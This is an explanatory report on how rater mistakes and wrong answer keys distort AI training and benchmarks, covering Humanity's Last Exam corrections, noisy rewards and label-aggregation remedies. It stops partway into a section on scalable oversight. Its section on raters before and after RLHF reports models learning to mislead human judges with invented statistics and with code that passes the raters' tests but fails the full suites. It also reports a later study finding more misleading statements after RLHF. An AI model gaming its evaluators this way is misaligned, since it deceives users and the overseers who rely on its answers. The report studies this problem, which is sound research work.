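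But even a small share of deceptive items can cause most of the errors that remain after voting. Suppose that 5% of items are deceptive, and that raters get 35% of these right and 85% of the rest. With one label per item, 17.5% of labels are wrong, and deceptive items account for less than a fifth of the errors. With a majority vote of five raters, only about 6% of labels are wrong, but deceptive items account for 60% of the errors. With 101 raters, nearly all the remaining errors are on deceptive items. Voting makes the labels much more accurate overall, but the remaining errors are the ones on which raters agree most strongly.

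Such questions also come up outside psychology experiments. CUHK Business School gives the example of a person who borrows $100 and repays $10 a month for a year. The repayments total $120, so the interest rate appears to be 20%. But the borrower repays most of the money well before the year ends, so the effective annual rate is 41.3%. Meyer predicts, but has not yet shown, that people will make this mistake and stick to it even after hearing the explanation. It is easy to imagine a user asking a chatbot about such a loan and a rater preferring the answer of 20%.

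Judging an answer is also different from producing one, and it may be easier. In one experiment, Meyer and Frederick told some people that a bat cost $100 and a ball cost $10. Others worked out the prices from a version of the puzzle, and most wrongly arrived at the same figures. The researchers then asked everyone whether the two prices differed by $100. Hardly anyone who had been told the prices said yes, but three-quarters of those who had worked out the wrong figures did.

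A rater who reads an AI's wrong answer before trying the problem may therefore catch the error, while one who solves it first may defend the same error. So it is risky to assume that raters will judge better if they write down their own answer beforehand. But raters usually read the question before the answers, and 10 cents comes to mind almost at once. Their situation is closer to the experiment in which people considered whether the answer might be 5 cents, and more than two-thirds of those people still got it wrong.

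## What faulty labels do to trained models and test results

Random errors in labels mostly make training and testing slower and more expensive. Errors that raters share can lead a developer to release the worse system, or to train a chatbot that exploits the raters' mistakes.

### Random and shared errors in a win rate

Suppose chatbot A deserves to win a share p of its comparisons with chatbot B, and raters pick the wrong winner at random in a share e of them. A keeps most of the wins it deserves, (1 − e)p, and also gets some that it doesn't, e(1 − p). Added together, these give

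recorded win rate = e + (1 − 2e)p

If A's true win rate is 60% and e is 25%, its recorded win rate is 55%. The margin above one half shrinks from ten points to five. The number of judgements a test needs is inversely proportional to the square of that margin, so this test needs four times as many. The table applies the earlier rule (2.63 divided by the square of the margin) to a true win rate of 60%.

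| Labels wrong at random | Recorded win rate | Judgements needed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 263 |
| 5% | 59% | 325 |
| 10% | 58% | 411 |
| 20% | 56% | 731 |
| 25% | 55% | 1,052 |
| 40% | 52% | 6,575 |
| 50% | 50% | No number is enough |

According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, error rates in real preference labels mostly fall between 5% and 20%. Some projects may have higher rates. Anthropic's researchers and its crowdworkers agreed 63% of the time, which would mean an error rate of 24.5% if both groups were equally accurate and made independent errors.

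As long as e is below one half, random error can't put the wrong chatbot ahead in a large enough test. A developer who knows e can calculate A's true rate, p = (recorded rate − e)/(1 − 2e). A wrong estimate of e changes the size of A's calculated lead but not which chatbot is ahead. With a recorded rate of 55%, A's true rate would be 58% if e were 20% and 62.5% if e were 30%.

Random error can still mislead a developer who compares results from different tests. Suppose the old version of a chatbot wins 58% of comparisons against a rival, as judged by careful raters who are wrong 5% of the time. The new version then wins 55% against the same rival, as judged by tired raters who are wrong 25% of the time. The new version looks worse, but the true win rates are about 59% for the old version and 60% for the new one.

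Shared error can reverse the ranking within a single test. Suppose B sounds more confident than A when B is wrong, so raters choose B in a quarter of the pairs where A is better, and never make the opposite mistake. A is still better in 60% of pairs, but its recorded win rate is 45%, so the worse chatbot wins. Only 15% of the labels are wrong, fewer than in the example with random error. Increasing the number of judgements from 1,000 to 100,000 cuts the margin of error from about three points to 0.3, which makes the developer more certain of the wrong ranking.

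### Wrong answers in the key

Mistakes in an answer key distort test results too. If a share w of the key's answers is wrong, a model that answers every question correctly scores 1 − w. A model can score higher only by giving some of the same wrong answers as the key.

A model that gives the same wrong answer as the key is marked correct, which can change a ranking. Suppose 20% of the key's answers are wrong. Model A is right on 90% of the correctly labelled questions and never gives the key's wrong answer on the others, so it scores 72%. Model B is right on 85% of the correctly labelled questions but gives the key's wrong answer on half of the others, so it scores 78%. Such matches are most likely on counterintuitive problems, where the model and the person who wrote the key may both choose the same appealing wrong answer.

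Humanity's Last Exam is the best-documented recent case. Nearly 1,000 experts contributed to the 2,500-question test, according to the University of Sydney (2026). The questions include translating an ancient script on a Roman tombstone and working out how many pairs of tendons a particular hummingbird bone supports. The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI put the test together, as Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) describe in *Humanity's Last Exam*. Reviewers didn't have to check a solution in full if doing so would take more than five minutes.

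FutureHouse, an organisation that builds AI tools for science, used human reviewers and AI to audit the chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam. It judged about 29% of the answers incorrect or misleading in light of published research, as The Decoder reported in *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*. FutureHouse then released a smaller set of questions that had passed its checks.

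The organisers probably made the problem worse by accepting only questions that leading models had failed. Suppose people submit 1,000 questions, and 50 have a wrong answer in the key. A model that answers any of those 50 correctly is marked wrong, so all 50 are likely to be accepted. If the models fail 20% of the other 950, another 190 are accepted. The share of questions with wrong answers in the key rises from 5% of those submitted to 21% of those accepted. A rushed review is therefore a bigger risk on a test that selects for difficulty.

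The organisers accepted that the test contained errors, although their estimates are lower than FutureHouse's. A month after announcing the test, Scale AI described an expanded feedback programme that paid people who reported major errors. Phan and colleagues report that experts in their audits disagreed with 15.4% of the answers overall. In biology, chemistry and health the figure was about 18%, or 25% with a single reviewer. They also planned an updated version called HLE-Rolling.

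Auditors make mistakes too, which could explain some of the gap between 18% and 25%. Suppose 18% of the answers are wrong. A reviewer who spots nine in ten of them, but also objects to 11% of the good answers, would dispute 25% of all answers, and more than a third of those objections would be mistaken. So part of the difference between the organisers and FutureHouse may come from the number of reviewers per question, and part from whether a misleading answer counts as an error.

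### Correcting the exam

In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) reviewed all 2,500 questions. Outside experts judged each question, answer and worked solution separately, while AI models tried each question eight times. A second group of experts weighed the results. If a question was faulty but repairable, two teams independently proposed corrections, and the experts settled on a final version.

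Only 668 questions passed unchanged. The team revised 1,143 and marked the remaining 689 as uncertain. Many of the revisions affected only the worked solution, which most people running the test don't use for scoring, so fewer than three-quarters of the answers were wrong. The uncertain questions might also be fine, because in fields such as engineering and the humanities the experts often couldn't settle whether an answer was right.

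One faulty question was about speculative decoding, a way of speeding up a language model. A draft model proposes words and a target model accepts or rejects them, so if the two models are identical, the target should accept every word. In the answer key, the acceptance rate was below 100%, on the grounds that different calculations on the hardware produce slightly different numbers. The person who wrote the key had confused a practical detail with a property of the method. A reviewer with only a few minutes could easily find the hardware explanation convincing.

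Zhai and colleagues ran leading models from late 2025 and early 2026 on the text-only questions before and after the corrections.

| Model | Original test | Corrected test |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4% | 48.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0% | 46.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4% | 43.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.0% | 38.8% |
| Qwen3-Max | 30.0% | 38.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 24.9% | 36.4% |
| Grok 4.1 | 19.9% | 29.0% |

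The corrections raised every score by about 8 to 12 points and broke a tie, but otherwise left the ranking unchanged. In this case, the errors undermined claims about how much the models knew more than claims about which was best. But the corrections did change the gaps between models. DeepSeek-V3.2 was 5.1 points behind Claude Opus 4.5 on the original test and 2.4 behind on the corrected one.

Models gained 30 to 40 points on the questions with a corrected problem or answer. For most models, the gain on the whole test was about 26% as large, which implies that about a quarter of the text-only questions had an error that affected scoring, well above the organisers' figure of 15.4%.

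The errors also made the models look more overconfident than they were, because some confident answers that had been marked wrong were right. Zhai and colleagues compared each model's stated confidence with its accuracy. On the corrected questions, GPT-5.2's calibration error fell from 63 to 28, where zero means that confidence matches accuracy.

Using AI models to check a test for AI models is somewhat circular. Experts were probably more likely to closely check questions where the models' answers differed from the key, and less likely to catch a mistake that the key and the models shared. This would raise the models' scores too much. The experts made the final decisions, and the Qwen model, from the same company as the researchers, gained no more than its rivals. But the process could still miss errors that people and models both tend to make.

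### Training on wrong answer keys

Developers also use answer keys in training. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model attempts a problem, and software rewards it if its final answer matches the key. If the key is wrong, the software withholds the reward from right answers and sometimes rewards wrong ones.

*Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) trained models on maths problems with varying shares of wrong answers. Accuracy fell steadily as the share rose, and was measurably lower even at 20% to 30%. When every answer was wrong, the model scored 11.4% lower on AIME, a difficult school competition, than a model trained on correct answers, and 8.6% lower on the easier MATH-500 test. With only 10% of answers wrong, the model's solutions were 76 tokens shorter. The researchers suggest that wrong rewards discourage the long reasoning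 that hard problems need.

In one experiment, half of the answers were wrong, and improved training algorithms did little to help. They all did 3.1% to 7.3% worse than ordinary training on correct answers. So errors in an answer key don't simply average out over many problems, at least at these rates. A developer may do better to spend money on correcting the key than on finding an algorithm that tolerates the errors.

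### Flipped labels in reward models

Random mistakes seem to do less harm to reward models. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024) swapped the winner and loser in some comparisons and found that accuracy hardly changed until 30% to 40% of the labels were wrong. A reward model pools many similar comparisons, so if 70% of them favour the better kind of answer, the majority is still right. The swaps sometimes improved the reward model's estimates of how likely it was to be right. On one dataset, the calibration error fell from 0.183 to 0.086 with 30% of labels swapped, presumably because the noise reduced the model's overconfidence.

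*Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) found a similar pattern when it trained an 8-billion-parameter model on HelpSteer2 with some labels replaced by random ones. The model scored 80.4% on a test for reward models with a quarter of the labels replaced, and 75.7% with half replaced. A random label is sometimes right by chance, so replacing half of the labels is roughly like flipping a quarter of them. Between the two conditions, the model's safety score hardly changed, but its reasoning score fell from 72.2% to 61.9%. Raters' random mistakes may therefore do more harm where the differences between answers are subtle.

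*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) used a more realistic kind of noise. The researchers drew labels from the Bradley–Terry formula, so close pairs got the wrong label more often than clear ones. The noise changed 33.6% of the 300,000 labels. The results followed the same mathematical trend as with clean labels, but fitted it a little less closely. The researchers suspect more comparisons are needed to average out the noise. If the wrong labels were spread evenly, the 300,000 comparisons would be equivalent to about 32,000 clean ones under the rule from the start of this section.

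### A signal that fades unnoticed

Wu, who had found that people often defend an answer they didn't choose, also tested how well a developer would notice faulty labels. Wu made versions of a set of 160,800 comparisons from the public Anthropic data, with between 0% and 50% of the labels flipped at random. Wu trained two kinds of reward model on each version, one with 86 million parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns) and one with 2 billion, then tested them on 8,552 comparisons with unchanged labels.

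The usual test is pairwise accuracy, or how often the reward model gives the winning answer the higher score. For the smaller model, accuracy fell by only 0.9 percentage points with 10% of labels flipped, 2.5 points with 20% and 4.5 points with 30%. Wu also measured the average gap between the winning and losing answers' scores. Flipping 16.3% of the labels halved this gap for the smaller model, and flipping 32.6% halved it for the larger one.

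A smaller gap is roughly what the theory predicts, because flipped labels shrink the gaps between scores the same way guessing does. With 16.3% of labels wrong, a true gap of three points becomes about 1.4. The better answer still has the higher score, so halving the gap doesn't lose half of the information. In RLHF, however, halving every reward has the same effect as doubling the penalty for moving away from the original chatbot, so the chatbot learns less from the raters unless the developer adjusts the penalty.

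The models' choices also differed more than the accuracy figures suggest. With 10% of labels flipped, the smaller model picked a different winner from the clean model on 11.3% of the test pairs. Accuracy fell by only 0.9 points, so about 6.1% of the pairs must have gone from right to wrong and 5.2% from wrong to right. Some of these changes would happen between any two training runs, particularly on close pairs.

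Errors in the test labels probably hid some of the damage too. Wu's test comparisons came from the same crowdworkers as the training data, so about 24.5% of their labels may also be wrong by the earlier estimate, though Wu puts the figure at 10% to 15%. If those errors are independent of the reward model's, the win-rate formula also applies to accuracy. The smaller model's recorded accuracy fell from about 67% to 63% with 30% of labels flipped, which would correspond to a true fall from about 84% to 75%. Testing a reward model on one-shot labels is therefore likely to understate the effect of errors in its training data.

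By the same estimate, many of the labels in Wu's training data were wrong before any were deliberately flipped. Flipping 16.3% of labels at random would bring the total share of wrong labels to about 33%, and flipping 32.6% would bring it to about 41%. These totals are less than the sum of the original error rate and the flip rate because flipping a wrong label corrects it. Reward models in commercial use are also much larger than Wu's and may tolerate more errors.

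To see whether the damage would affect a chatbot, Wu had a model write 64 answers to each of 200 prompts, and used each reward model to pick the best. The reward model trained on the original labels then scored the chosen answers. Selecting from 64 answers raised this score by 0.335 when the labels were clean, but by almost nothing when half of them were flipped, as expected, because such labels contain no information about quality. But the corrupted reward models' own scores kept rising as the number of answers grew, so a developer who watched only those scores would think the selection was working.

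These scores rise because only the highest is picked, and the highest of 64 scores will almost always be higher than the highest of two. The clean reward model isn't a perfect measure of quality either, because it learned from the same crowdworkers. Wu's test measures the loss of whatever those crowdworkers rewarded, which isn't necessarily a loss of quality.

Random errors also made the reward models' scores depend more on answer length. The correlation between length and score rose from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.29 with 30% of them flipped. With half flipped, the smaller model still ranked answers partly by length, though the labels did not favor longer or shorter answers. Random mistakes by raters can therefore produce a consistent bias in a model trained on their labels.

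Wu found ways to detect the flipped labels, but they require either a clean model for comparison or several models trained on the same data. Without these, even gross errors can go unnoticed. Wu cites a bug in UltraFeedback, a widely used set of AI-generated ratings, that people found only by inspecting the data months after its release. Correcting the bug changed the preferred answer in nearly half of the examples.

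### Mistakes on close pairs

Because raters are least consistent on close calls, Wu also flipped the labels on the 30% of pairs with the closest scores and, separately, on the 30% with scores furthest apart. Flipping the close pairs nearly destroyed the signal in both reward models, while flipping the clear pairs left it largely intact. The smaller model's choices differed from those of its clean version on 40% of test pairs when the close pairs were flipped and on 23% when the clear pairs were.

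Wu suggests that close pairs drive much of a reward model's learning. The Bradley–Terry formula only partly supports this. Under the formula, a comparison changes the scores with a strength equal to one minus the probability the model gave to the recorded choice, so more surprising labels have a larger effect. A close pair has a strength of about 0.5 whether or not its label is flipped. A clear pair with a three-point gap in scores has a strength of about 0.05 if its label is right, but 0.95 if it is flipped. By this measure, flipping the labels of clear pairs should do more harm. Wu's result held for two quite different reward models, but it needs repeating on other data.

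It also seems to conflict with *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024), which found that the 20% of pairs with the weakest preferences made the reward model worse, and that flipping their labels made it better. The two projects may have selected different kinds of pairs. Most of the flipped labels were probably wrong, since flipping them helped, whereas Wu's close pairs may have included many correct labels. Both results suggest that a dataset's overall error rate is a poor guide to the harm, because errors in a random 10% of labels may matter little, while the same number of errors in particular pairs may matter a lot.

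In all of these experiments, the researchers flipped labels regardless of what the answers said. But when raters share a shortcut, such as preferring the more confident answer, their errors depend on the answers, and more comparisons only make the reward model learn the mistake more precisely. To find out how this affects a chatbot, researchers have to train one on such judgements and show its answers to people.

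### Raters before and after RLHF

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) did this for two tasks with known right answers. In the first, a model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose one of two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. In the second, a model wrote a program to solve a coding problem. A program counted as correct if it passed a full set of tests, which averaged 34 per problem.

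Thirty-five people, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, judged the answers about passages. They had three minutes for each answer and could see the passage. Someone who reads 250 words a minute would get through only a fifth of a 5,000-token passage (about 3,700 words) in that time. Ten computer science or electronic engineering students judged the programs. They had ten minutes for each and could write tests and run the code. Both groups earned more for correct judgements.

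The researchers trained the models with three kinds of reward. For the passages, they used two reward models, one trained on people's judgements of similar arguments and the other on votes from Chatbot Arena. For the programs, they rewarded passing the two easiest tests, because the students had written only 2.4 simple tests per program on average in a trial run. This reward matched the students' judgements almost as well as those judgements matched one another (a correlation of 0.59 compared with 0.63).

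RLHF raised the rate at which people approved of the answers by 6.0 points with the first reward, 9.4 with the second and 14.3 for programs, but the answers were hardly more likely to be correct. The table shows how often the raters were wrong and how often they accepted wrong answers.

| Task and reward | Error rate before | Error rate after | False positive rate before | False positive rate after |
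|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passages, reward from judgements of arguments | 42.9% | 58.5% | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Passages, reward from Arena votes | 40.8% | 48.2% | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, reward from two easy tests | 31.3% | 45.7% | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Someone guessing between the two answers would be wrong half the time. The people judging passages did only a little better than guessing before RLHF, and with one of the rewards they did worse than guessing afterwards. To calculate the false positive rates fairly, Wen and colleagues used only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

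The raters used the full three minutes for the passages both before and after RLHF, and spent slightly longer on the programs after it (558 seconds compared with 540), so they hadn't become lazier. Between 71% and 90% of them made more mistakes after RLHF, depending on the task and reward, which is too many for the result to be explained by a few gullible people.

Wen and colleagues also compared the model's wrong answers before and after RLHF. Before, it sometimes argued for one answer and then switched to the other, which was easy to spot. Afterwards, its arguments were more consistent and its invented evidence was more convincing. In one case it made up economic statistics about academic publishing, and the rater cited them as a reason to agree. Its programs also became harder to read, with fewer separate functions. One passed every test the rater wrote but only 26.8% of the full set.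 The program from before RLHF for the same problem had passed 58.3% of the full set but failed the rater's first test.

If these raters had been testing the models for a developer, they would have reported clear progress where there was almost none. When the researchers rewarded actual correctness instead, the answers improved, and the wrong ones misled people far less often. Wen and colleagues conclude that ordinary RLHF can teach a model to exploit people's weaknesses without anyone intending it.

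### Missing text in the training

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll dispute that the RLHF was ordinary. They examined the code and found that, during training on questions about passages, the model received only the first 482 tokens of each passage, about a tenth of the average length, and the reward models received none of it. When they had GPT-4o compare the full passages with the shortened ones, it classified 86% to 89% of the shortened ones as lacking enough information to settle the answer.

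A model that can't find the right answer can raise its reward only by arguing more convincingly. A reward model without access to the passage can't distinguish an accurate quotation from an invented one. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the original training, the model ended up choosing the same letter about 98% of the time, whatever the question. It had apparently learned to justify a fixed choice instead of working out the answer.

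They then reran the training with the reward from Arena votes, giving both models the full passage. They also switched to a newer model that could handle longer text, had it reason before answering, and rewrote the reward model's instructions. Accuracy rose to more than 70%, whereas it had stayed at about 50% in the original. Reward and accuracy now rose together, so there was no sign that the model was gaining reward through persuasive but wrong answers.

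Chandna and colleagues had changed several things at once, so they also tried their new version with the text cut again. Accuracy went back to roughly chance, which confirms that the missing text had stopped the model from improving. In the original experiment, however, accuracy had fallen while the reward rose, and this time it didn't. Either the newer model or the new instructions must therefore also have contributed to removing that pattern. They take this as a sign that the original result was fragile.

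They had a limited computing budget and reran only one of the three setups. They also didn't recruit any raters, so they can't say how often people would accept the new model's wrong answers. A model's mistakes can become more convincing even as it becomes more accurate. Their result removes the main reason to expect this in the setup they reran, but doesn't rule it out.

Chandna and colleagues' criticism of the programming experiment is weaker. The training cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited each program to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged the model to write dense code that is harder to check. They didn't test this explanation, and they say they would be somewhat surprised if it accounted for most of the effect.

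Wen and colleagues replied that they hid the passage from the reward model on purpose, because real raters don't have time to check a long article and a reward model without the article is in a similar position. They also said that popular training software commonly cuts long text, though they accepted that leading companies may have the computing power to avoid this. They still call the effect unintended because they never instructed the model to deceive people or explicitly rewarded it for doing so. Chandna and colleagues object that the paper doesn't mention the missing text. They also point out that the earlier experiments it followed gave judges other help, such as a tool that checked quotations.

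The reply is more convincing about the reward model than about the chatbot. A rater with three minutes does miss most of the passage, and a reward model trained on hurried judgements may learn little about whether an argument is true. But hiding the passage from the chatbot doesn't imitate anything about raters, and it removes the option of answering correctly, which a chatbot would normally have. A chatbot that can raise its reward by being right has less to gain from inventing evidence.

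The dispute doesn't affect the error rates measured before RLHF. People with three minutes misjudged more than 40% of the answers about passages, and programmers with ten minutes misjudged 31% of the programs. They also accepted between 30% and 47% of the wrong answers. These tasks were hard and had a tempting wrong option, so the rates may not apply to everyday chatbot answers, but people did make these mistakes on questions with known answers. The answers produced after RLHF did mislead people more often, too.

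Whether ordinary RLHF causes such an increase is in doubt. For passages, the best evidence now suggests that the missing text was largely responsible. For programs, nobody has repeated the experiment with complete descriptions and a higher limit on length.

Chandna and colleagues don't dispute that training on human approval gives a model an incentive to mislead people, and they say this has happened in commercial products trained on users' feedback. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) provides some separate evidence. After RLHF, more than 80% of a model's responses got a perfect satisfaction score, a 48% increase. In a set of shopping conversations, the model also made more unverified claims and used more empty rhetoric, vague wording and literally true but misleading statements. However, the experiment didn't test whether raters who tried to check an answer would misjudge it more often.

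## Repeated labels, longer thought and AI assistance as remedies

Developers can collect more labels, give raters more time, let them talk to each other, or use AI to help or replace them. Each remedy reduces only some kinds of error, so the choice should depend on what is causing the errors.

| Remedy | What it can reduce | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| More labels, weighted by reliability | Random error | Mistakes that most raters share |
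| Breaks | Errors from falling vigilance | Errors from lack of knowledge |
| Check items and hidden repeats | Low effort and wavering | Mistakes a rater makes every time |
| More time | Hurried slips | Gaps in knowledge |
| Discussion | Slips and misreadings that someone can point out | Errors the whole group believes |
| AI suggestions | Gaps that the AI fills correctly | The AI's own mistakes |
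| AI judges | Tiredness and cost | Biases built into the judge |

### Estimating reliability without an answer key

When some raters are more accurate than others, an equal vote wastes part of what the best ones know. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate each person's error rate when nobody has the right answers. They were working on patient records, but the method suits labels of many kinds. *DAiSEE* (2016), a set of video clips labelled for boredom, confusion and engagement, sets it out as a loop:

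1. Guess the correct label for each item from the raters' votes.
2. Compare each rater's labels with those guesses to estimate the rater's error rates.
3. Work out the labels again, giving more weight to raters with lower error rates.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimates settle.

Suppose rater A is right 90% of the time and raters B and C are right 60% of the time, with independent errors. All three make the same 1,000 preference comparisons. The developer sees their votes but not the last two columns of this table.

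| Votes | Comparisons | Majority is right | A is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| All agree | 340 | 324 | 324 |
| A against B and C | 180 | 36 | 144 |
| B against A and C | 240 | 216 | 216 |
| C against A and B | 240 | 216 | 216 |
| Total | 1,000 | 792 | 900 |

A majority vote gets 79% of the labels right, which is worse than A alone. The method starts from that vote. A matches the majority on 820 comparisons, and B and C each match it on 760, so the method first estimates their accuracy at 82%, 76% and 76%. On the 180 comparisons where B and C outvote A, these estimates put the odds in favour of B and C at (0.76/0.24)² to 0.82/0.18, or about 10 to 4.6, which gives the majority a 69% chance of being right.

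In the next round, the method treats the majority as 69% likely to be right on each of the 180, and A as 31% likely, and estimates everyone's accuracy again. The majority's 69% falls to 59%, then 55%, and drops below half in the sixth round, when the method begins to favour A's label. It eventually settles on accuracies of 90% for A and 60% each for B and C, and 90% of its final labels are right. Dawid and Skene described the algorithm as "slow but sure". It can identify A as the most accurate because B and C each agree with A 58% of the time, but with each other only 52%.

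The full method estimates a separate rate for each kind of mistake, which helps with a rater who often passes unsafe answers but rarely flags safe ones. *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) tested it on simulated raters, with three labels per item. When the raters were a mix of experts and mediocre workers, the method recovered 88.7% of the true labels, compared with 85.4% for a majority vote. When error rates depended on the true category, it recovered 88.1%, compared with 79.4% for the majority vote. Weighting each rater's vote by a single reliability score did no better than the majority vote in either case.

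These gains require several raters per item, and most preference datasets have one. With one-shot labels, the method has nothing to compare.

### When the best rater looks like the worst

According to *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (2024), the key assumption of the Dawid–Skene method is that raters' errors are independent once we know the true label. This assumption fails on counterintuitive problems.

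Suppose five raters label 100 items, 20 of which have a tempting wrong answer. Four raters get the 80 ordinary items right but choose the tempting answer on the other 20. The fifth checks each item carefully and gets all 100 right. Because the method compares everyone with the majority, it gives the four raters an error rate of zero and the careful one an error rate of 20%. Repeating the method's steps doesn't change these estimates. A developer who then dismisses the rater with the highest estimated error rate loses the only person who got those 20 items right.

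*A General Model for Aggregating Annotations* (2023) calls the approach "a popularity contest for labels". The votes can't show whether the answers are right or reversed. In the earlier example, the votes would be exactly the same if every true label were reversed and the raters' accuracies were 10%, 40% and 40%. The mathematical limit on the error rate of *Snorkel* (2017), a system for combining unreliable labels, holds only if raters are right more than half the time on average.

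A developer can correct the estimates by including items with verified answers, but some of those items have to be deceptive. Otherwise the four raters in the example will pass every check.

### Reliability weighting in preference training

Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, applied the Dawid–Skene method to preference comparisons from MultiPref and HelpSteer2. They discarded pairs whose most likely true label was a tie, which removed 29% of MultiPref and 32% of HelpSteer2. A simple vote would have called about 12% of each dataset a tie.

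They trained chatbots directly on the remaining comparisons, without a reward model, and gave more weight to pairs on which reliable raters agreed:

weight = (1 + tanh(1 − H)) / 2

H is the entropy of the vote, which is 0 when raters are unanimous and 1 when they are evenly split. The tanh function levels off for large values. With five equally reliable raters, a 5–0 vote gets a weight of 0.88, a 4–1 vote 0.64 and a 3–2 vote 0.51. A pair with a 3–2 vote still has more than half the influence of a pair with a unanimous vote.

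Huang and colleagues tried this on two models of 7 and 8 billion parameters, with three training methods and both datasets. They scored the models on tests in which an AI judge compares a model's answers with those of an older GPT-4. Of 36 scores, 32 rose and four fell slightly. With the most widely used training method and MultiPref, the larger model's win rate on one test rose from 43.7% to 46.6%.

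Fifteen of the gains were statistically significant, and ten of those came with SimPO, a method that worked poorly with HelpSteer2. SimPO alone had cut the larger model's win rate on the other test from 31.6% to 12.3%. Reliability weighting raised it to 25.6%, which was still lower than with no preference training.

The reliability estimates seem to matter more than the weights. In one set of runs, the length-adjusted win rate was 35.6% with ordinary training and 38.3% with the full method. It fell to 37.5% without the weights and to 35.8% without the reliability estimates. Part of the benefit may come from discarding contested pairs. Removing the pairs that raters felt least sure about gave 36.1%, but a closer comparison would remove as many pairs as the full method did, choosing those with the narrowest votes.

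It is also unclear what "reliable" means. HelpSteer2 doesn't identify its raters, so the team treated each label's position in the list as if it were a person. In MultiPref, some raters scored very low only because they had labelled few items. Zhang and colleagues attributed most disagreement in both datasets to taste. If they are right, a rater who consistently prefers short answers may count as unreliable for being in the minority.

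Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering out inconsistent raters improves reward models. Huang and colleagues' experiment doesn't settle this, because it measured agreement with other people, not self-agreement, and didn't train a reward model. Recruiting more consistent raters may be hard, since Ghafouri and colleagues found that demographic, political and psychological traits explained little or none of the variation in their measure of inconsistency.

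### Breaks, checks and bonuses

A break helps only if the rater is tired. The airport screeners and mammogram readers described earlier stayed accurate without frequent mandatory breaks, but both groups had more control over their time than many people who label data for AI.

Hidden repeats are a cheap way to test whether breaks help with labelling itself. A developer could assign breaks at random and, late in the session, repeat items from its first hour. Twenty repeats are too few to measure one person's consistency precisely, but 20 people with 20 repeats each provide 400. If self-agreement is around 80%, the standard error for the group is then about two percentage points, small enough to detect a drop of eight points. The test would miss a tired rater who falls into a stable habit, such as always choosing the longer answer.

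Check items and repeats need a developer who controls what people see. Chatbot companies also collect comparisons from ordinary users, who write their own prompts and won't answer twice. Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, propose showing these users answers from two models, one known to be better. If a typical attentive user prefers the better model's answer in a share μ of cases, a user with attention η chooses it with probability

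1/2 + η(μ − 1/2)

With μ at 70%, a fully attentive user picks the better model 70% of the time, and one who clicks at random on half of the pairs picks it 60% of the time. Cai and Li estimate each user's attentiveness, η, and train only on labels from attentive users. They report that this improves the resulting models. The company needs a separate estimate of μ, because a user who picks the better model 60% of the time could be fully attentive with μ at 60%, or attentive on only a fifth of the pairs with μ at 100%. Cai and Li suggest getting that estimate by having experts label a few tens of examples.

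It takes many comparisons to tell two such users apart. After 100 comparisons, each user's rate has a standard error of about five percentage points, and the two users differ by ten. Taste can also be mistaken for inattention. A careful user who likes the weaker model's style will score low, while someone who is always swayed by the stronger model's confident tone will look very attentive.

Pay tied to quality has had mixed results. Bonuses for accuracy had small or uncertain effects on most of the reasoning problems discussed earlier, and Hata and colleagues found that strict thresholds for rejecting work led weaker workers to leave rather than improve. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) told some participants they could earn a £6 bonus, which had no significant effect on their answers. But participants would earn it only if an AI that imitated their way of questioning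 became at least ten percentage points more accurate, and nobody achieved this. A bonus for correct answers might have worked better.

Most preference data have no answer key, so a developer may be tempted to pay raters for agreeing with each other instead of for being correct. That would reward people for guessing what everyone else will say. On the bat-and-ball problem, a rater who knew the answer was 5 cents would earn more by writing 10 cents, the common wrong answer.

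### Discussion and second thoughts

Experiments by Lawson, Evans and their colleagues showed that giving people longer to think usually helps only a little. Another person may notice something that the first would miss even with more time.

Some projects use discussion to settle labels. In *PRISM* (2026), a project on recovering a chatbot's instructions from its internal activity (unrelated to the preference dataset of the same name), two raters scored items separately. They then went back to the source material, discussed each disagreement and agreed on a final label. The project used these labels to calibrate an AI judge. Kunilovskaya and colleagues resolved their differences over research papers in a similar way. The procedure catches misreadings, but it misses cases where both raters made the same mistake, because they discuss only their disagreements.

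Whether discussion helps depends on who wins the argument. Suppose three people discuss the bat-and-ball problem and each has a 32% chance of having solved it. If one correct person can always convince the others, the group is right 69% of the time. If the group goes with the majority, it is right 24% of the time. If a randomly chosen member always gets their way, the group is right 32% of the time, the same as one person alone.

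The first outcome is more likely with arithmetic, because anyone can check the answer by adding 5 cents to $1.05. But people who get this problem wrong tend to find it easier than those who get it right, so they may argue with more confidence. A confident rater who is wrong is more likely to persuade the others when nobody can demonstrate the answer in a line or two. If two raters doubt a fake legal citation and a third insists that it is genuine, all three may end up labelling it genuine, whereas a vote without discussion would have given the right label.

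Discussion also makes agreement less informative, because three people who reached the same answer separately provide more evidence for it than three who talked first. Developers can keep that evidence by recording everyone's label before the discussion. They can then check a sample of the changed labels to see whether they improved.

Having raters justify their labels is a weaker safeguard, because people in Wu's experiment wrote sensible reasons for answers they had not chosen. Making raters consider the case for a different label may be more useful.

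### Asking an AI for help

Bowman, Hyun and colleagues reported encouraging early results in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022). Scalable oversight means supervising AI systems that may know more than their supervisors. The researchers let people talk to an unreliable chatbot while answering hard multiple-choice questions. Some questions were exam questions from MMLU, a test of specialist knowledge. Others were about stories of some 5,000 words and had a five-minute limit.

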